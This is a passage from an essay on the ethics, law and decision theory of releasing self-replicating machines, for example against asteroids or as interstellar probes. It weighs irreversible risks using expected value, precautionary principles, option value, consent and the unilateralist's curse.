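The strongest reason to send replicators far into space is that humanity, or life itself, might then survive a catastrophe on Earth. If each of six settlements has an independent one in ten chance of being destroyed in a given period, the chance of losing all six is one in a million. The benefit could be enormous, but how much weight it deserves against an irreversible risk is a separate question.

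However, six settlements are very different from 282 billion machines. People could send ordinary probes to a few nearby stars and follow them with ships, so insurance alone hardly requires a self-sustaining release. If the same replicators operated at every settlement, the settlements' fates would also no longer be independent, because a mutation or a hostile command that spread between stars could destroy them all, including the one on Earth. Ellery presents his probes as scouts that would find out what settlers need, so they would not save anybody until people followed them.

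*Directed panspermia*, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with microbes, is meant to protect the survival of life rather than of people. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that another civilisation might have started life on Earth this way. In his 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Ornstein treated their cargoes of microbes and Tipler's machines as two substitutes for living travellers. The chemist Michael Mautner has long argued that humans should seed other worlds themselves, because life is valuable and we can help it to continue.

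Sending microbes is probably the form of interstellar release that people could attempt soonest, because microbes already exist and replicate. It is also the hardest to control, because microbes can become a rich biosphere only by evolving, and nobody can specify what they will evolve into.

### What could go wrong on other worlds

If a seeded world did produce animals, many of them would suffer. Gary O'Brien argued in a 2022 paper that this is a strong reason against directed panspermia. On Earth, many species produce far more young than can survive, and most die early from hunger, disease or predators. A successful mission might start hundreds of millions of years of such suffering on a planet where nothing had suffered before.

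A defender could reply that animals also enjoy their lives, and that O'Brien's reasoning seems to imply that a lifeless Earth might have been better. Nobody knows how to compare the good and the bad in the life of a fish or an insect. But this uncertainty counts more against seeding a new world than against preserving Earth, because Earth's animals already exist and have interests, while leaving an empty planet alone deprives nobody of anything. If the seeding went badly, the senders could do nothing to help. Machines that feel nothing would avoid this objection, but Tipler's machines would have human-level intelligence, so they might have feelings.

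Probes might also destroy existing life, which could be very hard to recognise. After fifty years of landers on Mars, scientists still can't say whether anything lives there, and a replicator would have to determine without human help whether a world around another star was empty. A cautious designer could greatly reduce the danger by restricting the machines to small, airless asteroids, as long as every copy kept the restriction.

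The loss of lifeless places matters less, but it still matters. Ellery told Universe Today that the Moon and asteroids are "just hunks of rock" and that he saw nothing wrong with using them. This seems right for most asteroids, and certainly for one about to kill millions of people. But the samples NASA brought back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023 contained amino acids and salts left by ancient brine, which are evidence about how the chemistry of life began. Machines that consumed asteroids throughout the solar system would destroy much of that evidence before anyone had studied it.

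### What the law requires

Several rules in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 apply to replicators, although it was not written with them in mind. States are responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise private activities there. They must avoid harmful contamination of other celestial bodies, and must consult other states before any activity that might harmfully interfere with those states' work. They may not claim a celestial body as national territory.

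A state could continue to supervise machines on a nearby asteroid, but it could hardly supervise a probe a hundred light years away. If it licensed a private company to release such a probe, it would be promising supervision it could not provide. The Outer Space Treaty's duty to consult would give other countries a chance to object to either plan, but not a veto.

Liability is less clear. Under a separate 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, but must pay for damage in space only if the state or its people were at fault. A copy built on an asteroid was never launched. A court might treat it as part of the original object, but no court has had to decide. Any state planning such a release ought to accept liability in advance for all the descendants.

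The treaty also forbids states to station nuclear weapons in space, and the test ban treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions there. Ellery sees avoiding this legal difficulty as an advantage of replicators. But governments facing an impact could agree to an exception for particular bombs, which they could inspect and count. That seems easier than agreeing on how to supervise a growing population of machines.

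The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, sets more detailed rules for planetary protection, which space agencies generally follow although they are not legally binding. The requirements depend on the mission and its destination. A lander on Mars must carry very few microbes, while a one-way mission to an asteroid like Bennu mostly needs paperwork. Missions that bring material back to Earth face further rules.

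These standards are designed to prevent contamination by living organisms, so a sterile replicator could meet them and still dismantle a world. Directed panspermia on Mars would deliberately violate them. The standards classify destinations within the solar system, so they offer little guidance on releases around other stars.

### Who bears the risk

In the asteroid plan, distance makes people on Earth safer from machines that escape control. The machines would be large, with mirrors that are easy to see, and would take weeks to copy themselves, whereas Freitas's microscopic replicators might take minutes. People would have time to notice a fault and respond. Distance protects them much less from misuse, because an asteroid worth deflecting is already on a path to Earth. Engineers could reduce this danger by testing the machines on asteroids that never cross Earth's orbit, as Ellery recommends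 for deflection technology.

For interstellar probes, distance mostly shifts the risk to others. If a faulty population 1,000 light years away turned back at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take 10,000 years to reach Earth. Nobody alive at the release would be in danger, but people living on Earth 10,000 years later would face machines that had been multiplying all that time. Any inhabitants of worlds closer to the machines would face them sooner. The risk is smaller only if harm to all of them matters less because they are far away or not yet born, and neither seems a good reason.

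The two releases also differ in who would benefit. Machines on an asteroid would mostly endanger the people they were meant to save. Those who sent replicators to the stars would get the satisfaction of sending them and perhaps some early discoveries, while nearly all the danger would fall on others.

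## How should an irreversible risk be weighed against the threat it might prevent?

The simplest way to decide whether to release replicators against an asteroid, or against anything else that could kill everyone, is to compare the chance of catastrophe with and without the release. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if nobody releases anything. Let r be the share of that chance which a release would remove, and q the chance that the release causes a catastrophe of its own that is just as bad. Releasing the machines then makes a catastrophe less likely if, roughly,

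p × r > q

This is an expected-value comparison, which normally multiplies how bad each outcome is by how likely it is. Because the two catastrophes are equally bad here, only their probabilities matter. Suppose p is 1 per cent, r is 50 per cent and q is 0.1 per cent. The release removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that saves 32 million lives on average.

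Doing nothing is rarely the only alternative to release, though. Suppose machines that cannot replicate would remove 40 per cent of the threat without posing an irreversible risk.

| Choice | Threat that remains | Risk from the release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Release replicators | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Use non-replicating machines | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Use both, if replicators also succeed wherever the other machines do | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
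| Use both, if replicators halve whatever threat is left | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The replicators remove only 0.1 points more risk than the other machines, and they add the same amount, so the total risk is the same with either. Using both is better only if the replicators would often succeed where the other machines fail. Anyone who argues for a release therefore has to show what it would add to the best alternative.

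The two catastrophes may also differ in size. Suppose that replicators released after an earthquake would save 10,000 people but might cause human extinction. Counting only people alive now, the release would kill more people than it saves, on average, if the chance of extinction is above about one in 800,000. Engineers could hardly show that the risk is that low, because the failure rates of safeguards are so hard to measure.

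### A danger that lasts

Replicators that persist go on being dangerous every year. Suppose that their chance of causing a catastrophe is only 0.01 per cent a year. Over 1,000 years it comes to

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. After only 50 years or so, the accumulated risk exceeds the 0.5 points that the release removed. An asteroid either hits Earth on a known date or misses, so the whole benefit of deflecting it comes at once, but any machines left over would keep adding risk for as long as they lasted.

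Other threats also persist from year to year, so the yearly risk they pose has to be compared with the yearly risk of the release. If hostile replicators pose a risk of 0.03 per cent a year and a defensive release halves it, the release removes 0.015 percentage points of risk a year and adds 0.01 of its own. The release is worthwhile until somebody invents a better defence or the threat falls below 0.02 per cent a year. After that, the released machines do more harm than good, and people may be unable to remove them. A release that dies out after five years would add only about 0.05 percentage points in total.

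Assuming a constant yearly hazard may overstate the long-term risk. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the machines are perfectly safe and a 10 per cent chance that they carry a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the risk in the first year is 0.01 per cent. Over 1,000 years the risk comes to 6.3 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the hazard were known to be 0.01 per cent every year. Centuries without trouble would also be some evidence that the machines were safe, but the evidence would be weaker if they could evolve, because later machines would differ somewhat from those that had behaved well.

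### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Nick Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule *maxipok*. In the example, the release raises that probability from 99 to 99.4 per cent, so the rule supports it. If q were 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the release would lower the probability to about 98.5 per cent, and the rule would support refusing. Supporters and opponents of release can therefore both appeal to maxipok, and their disagreement would be about the values of p, r and q.

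The maxipok rule does make a difference when only one side of the comparison involves an existential risk. Any chance of extinction, however small, then outweighs the 10,000 earthquake victims. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* traces the idea to Bostrom's argument that someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing, and is neutral about risk, should put existential risk far ahead of everything else because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and it would be hard to follow as an exact rule.

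Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that a future can avoid catastrophe and still be much worse than it might have been. Its example is a strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but locks in authoritarian control and makes all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If the best future is worth 100, keeping the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government only 95. Releasing a worldwide shield of defensive replicators might be a mistake for the same reason, because whoever controlled the shield could hold power over everyone else indefinitely. A defender of maxipok could reply that a sufficiently bad lock-in is itself an existential catastrophe. That is true of a permanent tyranny, but a loss of 5 per cent is probably too small to count.

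### Waiting to learn more

A release that looks worthwhile today may still be a mistake if people will soon know more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this problem for irreversible decisions such as developing a wilderness. A developer who waits a year can still build, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Many writers call it option value.

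Suppose people can release replicators now or in a year's time. There is a 90 per cent chance that the machines are safe, and a 10 per cent chance that they have a flaw which makes q 1 per cent. On average q is 0.1 per cent, as before, so releasing them now is worth 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose that a year of tests would reveal the flaw. If there is no flaw, people release the machines and remove 0.5 points of risk. If there is one, they don't, because the release would add 1 point in order to remove 0.5. Waiting is worth

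0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

points on average, or 0.05 more than releasing now. People don't have to dislike risk to benefit from this. They gain because they can still say no if the tests go badly.

This assumes that the threat cannot strike during the year of waiting. If a share f of the threat falls within that year, waiting is worth 0.45 × (1 − f) points, which is less than the 0.4 points from releasing the machines now when f is more than one ninth. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years, waiting is still slightly better, at 0.405 points. If it is spread evenly over five, waiting is worth only 0.36 points, and releasing them now is better.

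The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Information about a threat often arrives without any intervention. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent, and within a week further observations had reduced it to almost nothing. But some information about how replicators behave in the open may come only from releasing them. If a year of laboratory tests would teach people nothing, waiting for the results only delays protection. A small trial release helps only if people can end it, and the trials of myxoma virus in the Murray Valley show how a small trial can become the full release.

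The loss from waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. Ellery's asteroid mission would take at least three years to arrive, so if the impact were three years and two months away, a three-month delay would make the mission arrive too late. People could keep the choice open by launching the payload at once and deciding during the flight whether to switch it on. Keeping defensive replicators in sealed stores would also preserve the choice.

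*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the 1974 work to a later theory of business investment. A firm that cannot get its money back may do better to wait even when a new factory looks profitable, so it should normally demand more than a bare profit before it builds. For the same reason, people considering a release should want its expected benefits to exceed its expected harms by some margin, unless waiting would take away their chance to act.

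### What precaution requires

The precautionary principle is the usual argument against taking an irreversible risk, but it has no agreed wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version could be cited in favour of a release, since an asteroid impact would damage the environment. The stricter Wingspread statement of 1998 places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and requires people to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

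Stephen Gardiner's version, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), uses a rule called *maximin*. People compare the worst possible result of each choice, then take the choice whose worst result is least bad. As a general rule this is too timid. Offered one choice that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5, a person who follows maximin takes the 7 or 6, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and applies maximin only if

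- nobody can estimate the chances reliably;
- people care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious choice guarantees;
- the other choices could have unacceptable results;
- those results are realistic.

A release meant only to make goods cheaper could easily meet all four conditions. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that factories can make the goods without free-living replicators, people would lose little by refusing, so they should refuse. But the second condition fails when the release is meant to prevent extinction, because refusing doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. The worst result of either choice is that everyone dies, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

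Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, illustrates how this differs from maximin with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail to save it, and in every case the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst possible outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The maximum regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding it.

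The choice resembles deciding whether to release a replicator to rescue an ecosystem. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and so prefers maximin. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Neither rule helps when both choices could end in extinction, because the worst outcome and the greatest possible regret are then the same for each.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, against Gardiner, that a handful of practices from navigation capture our intuitions about precaution better than any one rule. For replicators, comparable practices might include starting small, checking the machines' positions often and keeping a way to turn back. These practices are sensible, but people still need some way to decide what to do when turning back is impossible.

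It also matters why people want to be cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, from ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of not knowing the chances. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle. If so, that weakens the precautionary objection to an emergency release. When the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, even a very risk-averse person should prefer a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction to a 1 per cent chance. An ambiguity-averse person might refuse, because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact much better than anyone can calculate the chance that a new machine will spread out of control. But it would be odd to accept a higher chance of extinction just because we knew it more precisely.

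### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the principle should be reserved for *ruin*, which they define as irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They think it doesn't apply to a small amount of nuclear power, because an accident does only local damage, but does apply to genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. Their reasoning applies more strongly to a self-sustaining replicator than to most crops, which do badly without a farmer.

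They treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any chance of it then outweighs every finite benefit, so nobody may risk it for one. But if the threat is also ruin, the harm is infinite on both sides. A 0.6 per cent chance of an infinite loss then has the same expected value as a 1 per cent chance, although 0.6 per cent is obviously better. The only sensible way to choose is to compare the chances, p × r and q.

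They also warn that people who accept a small chance of ruin once will have the same reason to accept it again, and that ruin eventually becomes almost certain if they keep accepting it. A government that approves one emergency release should therefore consider how many similar emergencies it expects. Ignoring threats has the same problem, since people who ignore a hundred threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin, have about a 63 per cent chance of ruin overall.

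Taleb and colleagues also think it dangerous to ward off a threat by adding something new, as a defensive release does, because the side effects may bring about the ruin that people fear. They would rather remove the source of the threat or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. This is good advice about hostile replicators, because governments can inspect laboratories and restrict the equipment. It is much less useful against an asteroid, which no human activity produces. An impactor like DART also adds something new, but it can't multiply, so it would be acceptable under their distinction between local and spreading harm.

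### Does precaution forbid everything?

Neil Manson and Cass Sunstein object that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting. Manson considered what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires people to prevent any activity that might lead to catastrophe, however unlikely. The preventive measure might also lead to catastrophe, so the principle counts against it too. Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that most decisions carry risks on every side, and that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of those risks. He would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes whose chances nobody can estimate, under which people would avoid the worst case while still considering the drawbacks of doing so.

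Taleb and colleagues answer the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by arguing that everyday risks, such as crossing the road, cannot spread to everyone. This reply works for everyday risks, but in an emergency, both releasing the machines and withholding them could end in ruin.

Requiring some evidence for a danger, as Gardiner does, removes part of the problem. It excludes a merely imagined danger, such as a war caused by banning replicators, but not an asteroid whose orbit astronomers can measure. Daniel Steel also requires consistency, meaning that the standard that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. Suppose that a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to require action. That standard would require action against the asteroid, but it would also forbid using the replicators, which carry a 0.1 per cent risk themselves. A standard of 0.5 per cent would still require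 action against the asteroid and would permit the replicators. The principle no longer forbids everything, but the answer depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose, and on whether p and q fall on different sides of it.

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies that the principle may be a coherent decision rule. But coherence alone would not justify following it, since a rule never to release anything would also be coherent.

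A clear line might be easier to apply than a threshold, because people don't need to estimate q. Evans (2025) gives the example of human gene editing, where researchers may alter the cells of living people as long as the changes do not pass to later generations. The obvious equivalent for machines would allow releases only if the machines cannot copy themselves. But if people never make exceptions, they may sometimes end up worse off than if they had accepted the risk.

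Mark Bedau and Mark Triant considered how to make decisions about artificial cells when the odds are unknown, which they call deciding "in the dark". Nobody had yet made such cells from nonliving material. According to Sullins (2012), in *Mark A. Bedau and Emily C. Parke (eds): The Ethics of Protocells*, they criticise overly strong versions of the precautionary principle and call for courage, by which they mean careful, resolute steps rather than a rush into the unknown. Bedau and Emily Parke add that the benefits are as hard to estimate as the risks, and might be so great that it would be wrong to give them up. They want the research to continue under strong oversight.

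This is a good argument for laboratory research, where people can stop and learn from most mistakes, but a much weaker one for release. We usually admire courage in people who risk their own lives, and someone who releases a replicator risks everyone else's. Per Sandin has also based a precautionary principle on a virtue, but he chose caution. A brave person and a cautious one may disagree about a release even though both are acting virtuously.

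### Causing harm and allowing it

Many people think it matters how a disaster comes about as well as how likely it is. If an asteroid hits Earth after people refuse to release replicators, they have allowed deaths. If they release replicators that destroy the living world, they have caused deaths, which most of us think is worse. One way to include this is to count harm that people cause k times as heavily as harm they allow, so that a release is acceptable only if

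p × r > k × q

In the original example, p × r is five times q, so the release is acceptable if k is less than 5. But compared with the non-replicating machines, replicators add a benefit of only 0.1 points, the same as q, so choosing them is unacceptable if k is greater than 1.

Some people think we must never cause innocent deaths, whatever the benefit, but even they must allow some small risks of causing a death, or nobody could drive. It is hard to say how large a risk must be before it is forbidden, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. If the limit is 0.2 per cent, two releases that each carry a risk of 0.15 per cent are acceptable separately, but a plan to carry out both is not, because the combined risk is about 0.3 per cent.

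The distinction between causing and allowing harm also matters less when the release endangers the same people it protects. A surgeon may operate even though the operation could kill the patient, because the patient is more likely to die without it. Replicators sent to stop a very large asteroid would put everyone on Earth in roughly the patient's position, except that a patient can usually refuse. A government, unlike a bystander, has a duty to protect its citizens, so it can't defend itself just by saying that it did nothing.

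### A right not to have risks imposed

Hansson objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits as if they belonged to one person. He thinks people have a right not to have others put them at risk, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. On this view, driving may be acceptable because most of us endanger each other on the road and also benefit from traffic.

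Suppose everyone faces a 1 per cent chance of dying in an attack by hostile replicators. One country releases defenders that halve this chance for half the world's people but add 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk. The protected half now face a 0.6 per cent chance and the rest a 1.1 per cent chance. The average risk falls to 0.85 per cent, so the expected-value comparison supports the release. But the unprotected half face more risk and get no benefit. On Hansson's view, the benefit to the other half doesn't justify this, though extending the protection to everyone might.

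This seems right when a country could share the benefits of a release and chooses not to. It is less convincing when sharing is impossible, because a very small risk to one group could then prevent people from saving a much larger group. Future generations are also a problem for the view, because they can't take part in a system of give and take with people who died long before them, but may owe their existence to a release that saved their ancestors.

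### The lesser evil

Someone who offers a lesser-evil justification admits that an act harms people who have a claim not to be harmed, but defends it because it prevents something much worse. A typical example is burning a farmer's field to stop a fire from reaching a town. The act must be necessary and a last resort, and its harm must be proportionate to what it prevents.

It is hard to judge whether a release is necessary when the alternative is only partly effective. In the example, the non-replicating machines remove 40 per cent of the threat and the replicators 50 per cent. People could call a release necessary because nothing else achieves as much, but it is necessary only for the last 10 percentage points. Proportionality should therefore be judged by comparing the release with the best alternative, and on that comparison the ratio of benefit to risk is one to one. Most people would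 want a much better ratio, though philosophers disagree on how much better.

Last resort means that no safer option has a reasonable chance of working in the time left. People don't have to try everything else and fail first, since by then the asteroid may have arrived. Releasing the same machines can therefore be wrong when an impact is ten years away and justified when it is three years away.

People who justify causing harm as the lesser evil normally still owe compensation to those they harm. The town should pay the farmer for his field, and people who release replicators should be ready to compensate anyone the machines harm. They could compensate people for a ruined forest or a poisoned lake, but not for an extinction, so compensation can't make an existential risk any more acceptable.

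### When the numbers are guesses

The estimate of p may come from people who fear the threat, and the estimate of q from people who designed the machines. Both groups may want to act, and a fairly small error can change the answer. If q is 0.5 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, the original release has no benefit. If p is also a third of its estimated value, the release raises the chance of catastrophe from about 0.33 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

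Very low estimates of q deserve particular suspicion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose engineers calculate that q is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it were, then q is about 0.01 per cent, 100,000 times their figure.

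The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. His rule doesn't settle the question here, because a pessimist should raise both p and q. Critics also point out that people who always discount good news will end up with distorted beliefs. It would be better to demand the same standard of evidence for both numbers, so that someone who wants to act on a rough guess about the threat can't dismiss a rough guess about the replicators as speculation.

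Bostrom's rule offers the least protection against wishful estimates, because anyone who sincerely believes that a release would prevent extinction has an overwhelming reason to go ahead. Option value offers more, because if people can check an estimate before the deadline, doubt about it is a reason to wait and ask someone with no stake in the answer. The burden of proof in the Wingspread statement also helps, because it requires enthusiasts to persuade others that the machines are safe. But if they had to prove it beyond all doubt, nobody could ever approve a release, even one that would save everyone.

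Giving extra weight to harm that people cause also leaves room for error in estimating the risk. If they act only when the estimated benefit is more than five times the estimated risk, they can underestimate q by a factor of five without making a catastrophe more likely, provided they are right about the benefit. People who don't think causing harm is worse than allowing it may still want a similar margin because they expect their estimates to be optimistic.

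Sincerely believing that a release is the lesser evil isn't enough to justify it either. Armand-Delille sincerely but wrongly believed that his enclosure would contain myxoma virus. People who release a replicator need good evidence that it is necessary, and outsiders can judge necessity more easily than q. They can find out whether a rocket could reach the asteroid in time, or whether anyone has built a stock of non-replicating defenders. They should ask years in advance, while there is still time to build an alternative.

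## Who may decide on a release that affects everyone?

The people who judge that a release is necessary will usually be a small group, such as a government or a company, while the machines might reach people everywhere. In a lecture on 20 July 2005, Rothblatt, a lawyer who had founded companies in satellite radio and biotechnology, proposed a test for deciding when such a group may go ahead. She intended it for technologies that could affect the whole planet, where saving one person's life may endanger another's. It has three conditions:

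- The release most helps the people who are worst off, because they will suffer most if it goes wrong.
- Everyone it may put at risk consents, directly or through representatives.
- Somebody funds and audits compliance, so that the parties can't sign an agreement and then break it.

Rothblatt based these conditions partly on John Rawls's theory of justice and on Jürgen Habermas's view that policies need the agreement of the people they affect.

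Her example was releasing replicators in the open to help after a disaster, which the Foresight rule would forbid. She thought such a release could pass because its whole purpose would be to help people who are suffering, the victims' representatives could consent, and a monitoring organisation could check compliance.

Her answer on consent is too narrow to satisfy her own condition. People who have just lost their homes in a flood will probably agree to anything that might help, but the machines could also drift to the next country, whose people gain nothing from them and would also have to consent. The test also doesn't require a release to be necessary, so a release could meet all three conditions even if tents and water purifiers flown in from abroad would work just as well.

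### Stricter rules for medicine

Rothblatt (2007) was more cautious about medical replicators, which she thought doctors would probably need to revive people frozen after death. She required a physical barrier around the machines, and a monitoring and enforcement body separate from the organisation doing the reviving. But she suggested mostly radio signals for keeping the machines inside the operating theatre. Either a signal would shut down any machine that reached the edge, or the machines would stop working when they lost a signal transmitted only inside. Both are forms of broadcast architecture, and a machine with a broken receiver might fail to respond to the shutdown signal.

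In the same article, Rothblatt renamed her conditions Consent, Equipoise and Assurance. Governments, or bodies they choose, such as the World Health Organization, would consent on behalf of the Earth. Equipoise means giving the people at risk a share of the benefits. This is easier to apply than her original first condition. A release that saved everyone equally from an asteroid would not especially help the worst off, but it would give everyone a share.

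Rothblatt also estimated that equipment to detect stray machines at 600,000 sites would cost $60 million, at $100 each. Another 100,000 stations in poor areas would cost about $1 billion a year and offer basic health care to give people a reason to come and be checked. A prepaid contract of $40 million would earn 5 per cent interest, or $2 million a year, enough to pay ten auditors even if they fell out with the company they were auditing.

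She put the total at about $1.1 billion. This includes only one year of funding for the health stations, although the danger would last as long as the machines did. Endowing the stations the same way as the auditors would take $20 billion. Paying the auditors in advance is still a good idea, because a company that can stop paying its inspectors has some control over what they report.

Rothblatt (2010) suggested approving replicators by level of risk, as biologists did for recombinant DNA after their 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California.

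### One organisation with a monopoly

In her 2005 lecture, Rothblatt proposed a treaty organisation called IntelRep, with the exclusive right to produce replicators worldwide. She modelled it on Intelsat, the body countries had set up to run communications satellites. Every member would receive a small share for joining and could buy more, and she thought the United States might buy 20 to 30 per cent. Competing laboratories in Asia, the Americas and the Europe–Africa region would develop the technology. IntelRep would sell its products to members for resale and take part in inspections worldwide. Members would prosecute anyone else who tried to build replicators.

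A monopoly has a safety advantage, since fewer organisations would be able to release self-replicating machines. It would also give poor countries a stake in a technology that rich ones might otherwise keep to themselves.

The proposal handles consent less well. Rothblatt argued that a country consents to the risk by joining, but IntelRep would begin work after only a few countries had signed. She expected the rest to follow once the United States, Britain and China had joined. Until then, the members would impose a risk on countries that had not joined, and some countries might join only for fear of being left out. Joining would also mean consenting only to the technology in general, not to a particular release.

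She wanted IntelRep to make a profit so that its managers would have a reason to take risks and wouldn't think like bureaucrats. That is a bad incentive for people making irreversible decisions, and a worse one if the same organisation carries out the inspections. Her later rule that the monitors must be separate would help. Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001, four years before her lecture, so a treaty that gave one organisation a monopoly on replicators would need to prevent its members from selling it.

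### Can everyone consent?

If Rothblatt's second condition means that every person must agree, no release could ever meet it. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be about 8,000 refusals. Asking governments instead of individuals helps less than one might expect. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 98 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that they would all agree is

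0.98^193 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. A government could also hold out for money, knowing that nothing could happen without it. But some hold-outs have good reasons, as Australia would if New Zealand proposed a gene drive against possums. A rule that lets the others ignore hold-outs would override both kinds.

Future people can't consent. A parliament could appoint someone to speak for them, but that person would have to guess what they want. The best protection is probably to leave them able to change the decision. Consent usually matters partly because people can withdraw it, as Burkina Faso did a week after the mosquito release there. A self-sustaining release takes that power away from everyone born later, while a release that dies out in five years affects few people born too late to be asked.

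Some emergencies leave no time for consultation. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because most patients would want to be treated and waiting could kill them. A government might make the same argument for a release that had to happen within hours. But a surgeon who had months to ask a patient can't use the patient's unconsciousness as an excuse for not asking. Countries could agree years in advance on what kind of emergency would justify a release, how many machines they would allow and who would give the order. People would then be consenting to a procedure, which is less than consenting to the release itself but far better than no consent.

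Governments don't always represent the people at risk. A government that expected to profit from a release might carry it out in a region whose people had no vote. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, called for the consent or involvement of affected indigenous peoples and local communities before any gene drive release, "where appropriate". Local consent can conflict with national consent. In Burkina Faso, according to Target Malaria, the communities had agreed to a mosquito release that the national government then stopped. Villagers' views should count for a great deal when an organism would stay near their village. Their agreement is also necessary for a replicator that could cross a continent, but it doesn't settle the matter for anyone else.

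### Majority, veto or hypothetical consent

A majority vote prevents one hold-out from blocking everyone, but the result depends on how votes are allocated. If each country has one vote, a majority of countries could represent less than a tenth of the world's people. If votes are allocated by population, India and China have more than a third of them. Under either system, a majority could protect itself by endangering a minority.

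A veto protects the minority, but using it leaves everyone exposed to whatever the release was meant to prevent. A veto makes most sense for places that would face a special risk, such as the country where the machines will start. Giving every country a veto would be reasonable for a release meant to make goods cheaper, because people lose little if it never happens. It is much harder to justify when the release is meant to stop an asteroid that would kill people on both sides of the vote.

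Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they were well informed and reasonable. This *hypothetical consent* can include future people and takes no time, but the answer depends on how one imagines them reasoning. In the earlier example, a defensive release protects half the world but slightly raises the risk for the other half. Someone who didn't know which half she was in might well agree to it, because she would be safer on average. But she would refuse if she cared most about the worst position she could end up in, as Rawls thought people should when choosing the basic rules of a society.

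The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. Nobody is entitled to take a house just because its owner would have agreed to sell it. Hypothetical consent may show that a release is reasonable, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to carry it out. Enthusiasts can also easily imagine that everyone else would agree with them.

For an extinction threat, the best available rule seems to be requiring approval from a large majority of countries and consent from those that face special risks. Some people would still face a danger they had refused, but a release that could die out or be stopped would wrong them less.

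### The unilateralist's curse

In practice, if several parties have the machines, any of them can decide for all the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this is dangerous even when everyone means well. If each party acts on its own judgment, the machines will be released more often than is best, because a single party that overestimates the benefits can release them.

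Suppose a release would be a mistake, ten parties could each carry it out alone, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one party releases the machines is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40 per cent. With 50 parties it would be about 92 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of a harmful unilateral decision. The French doctor who tried to get rid of his own rabbits with a virus would be another.

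Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages parties from acting alone, and describe three ways to follow it. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can take into account that it may be the most optimistic of the group. They can also defer to a group decision, such as a vote, even if some of them still disagree.

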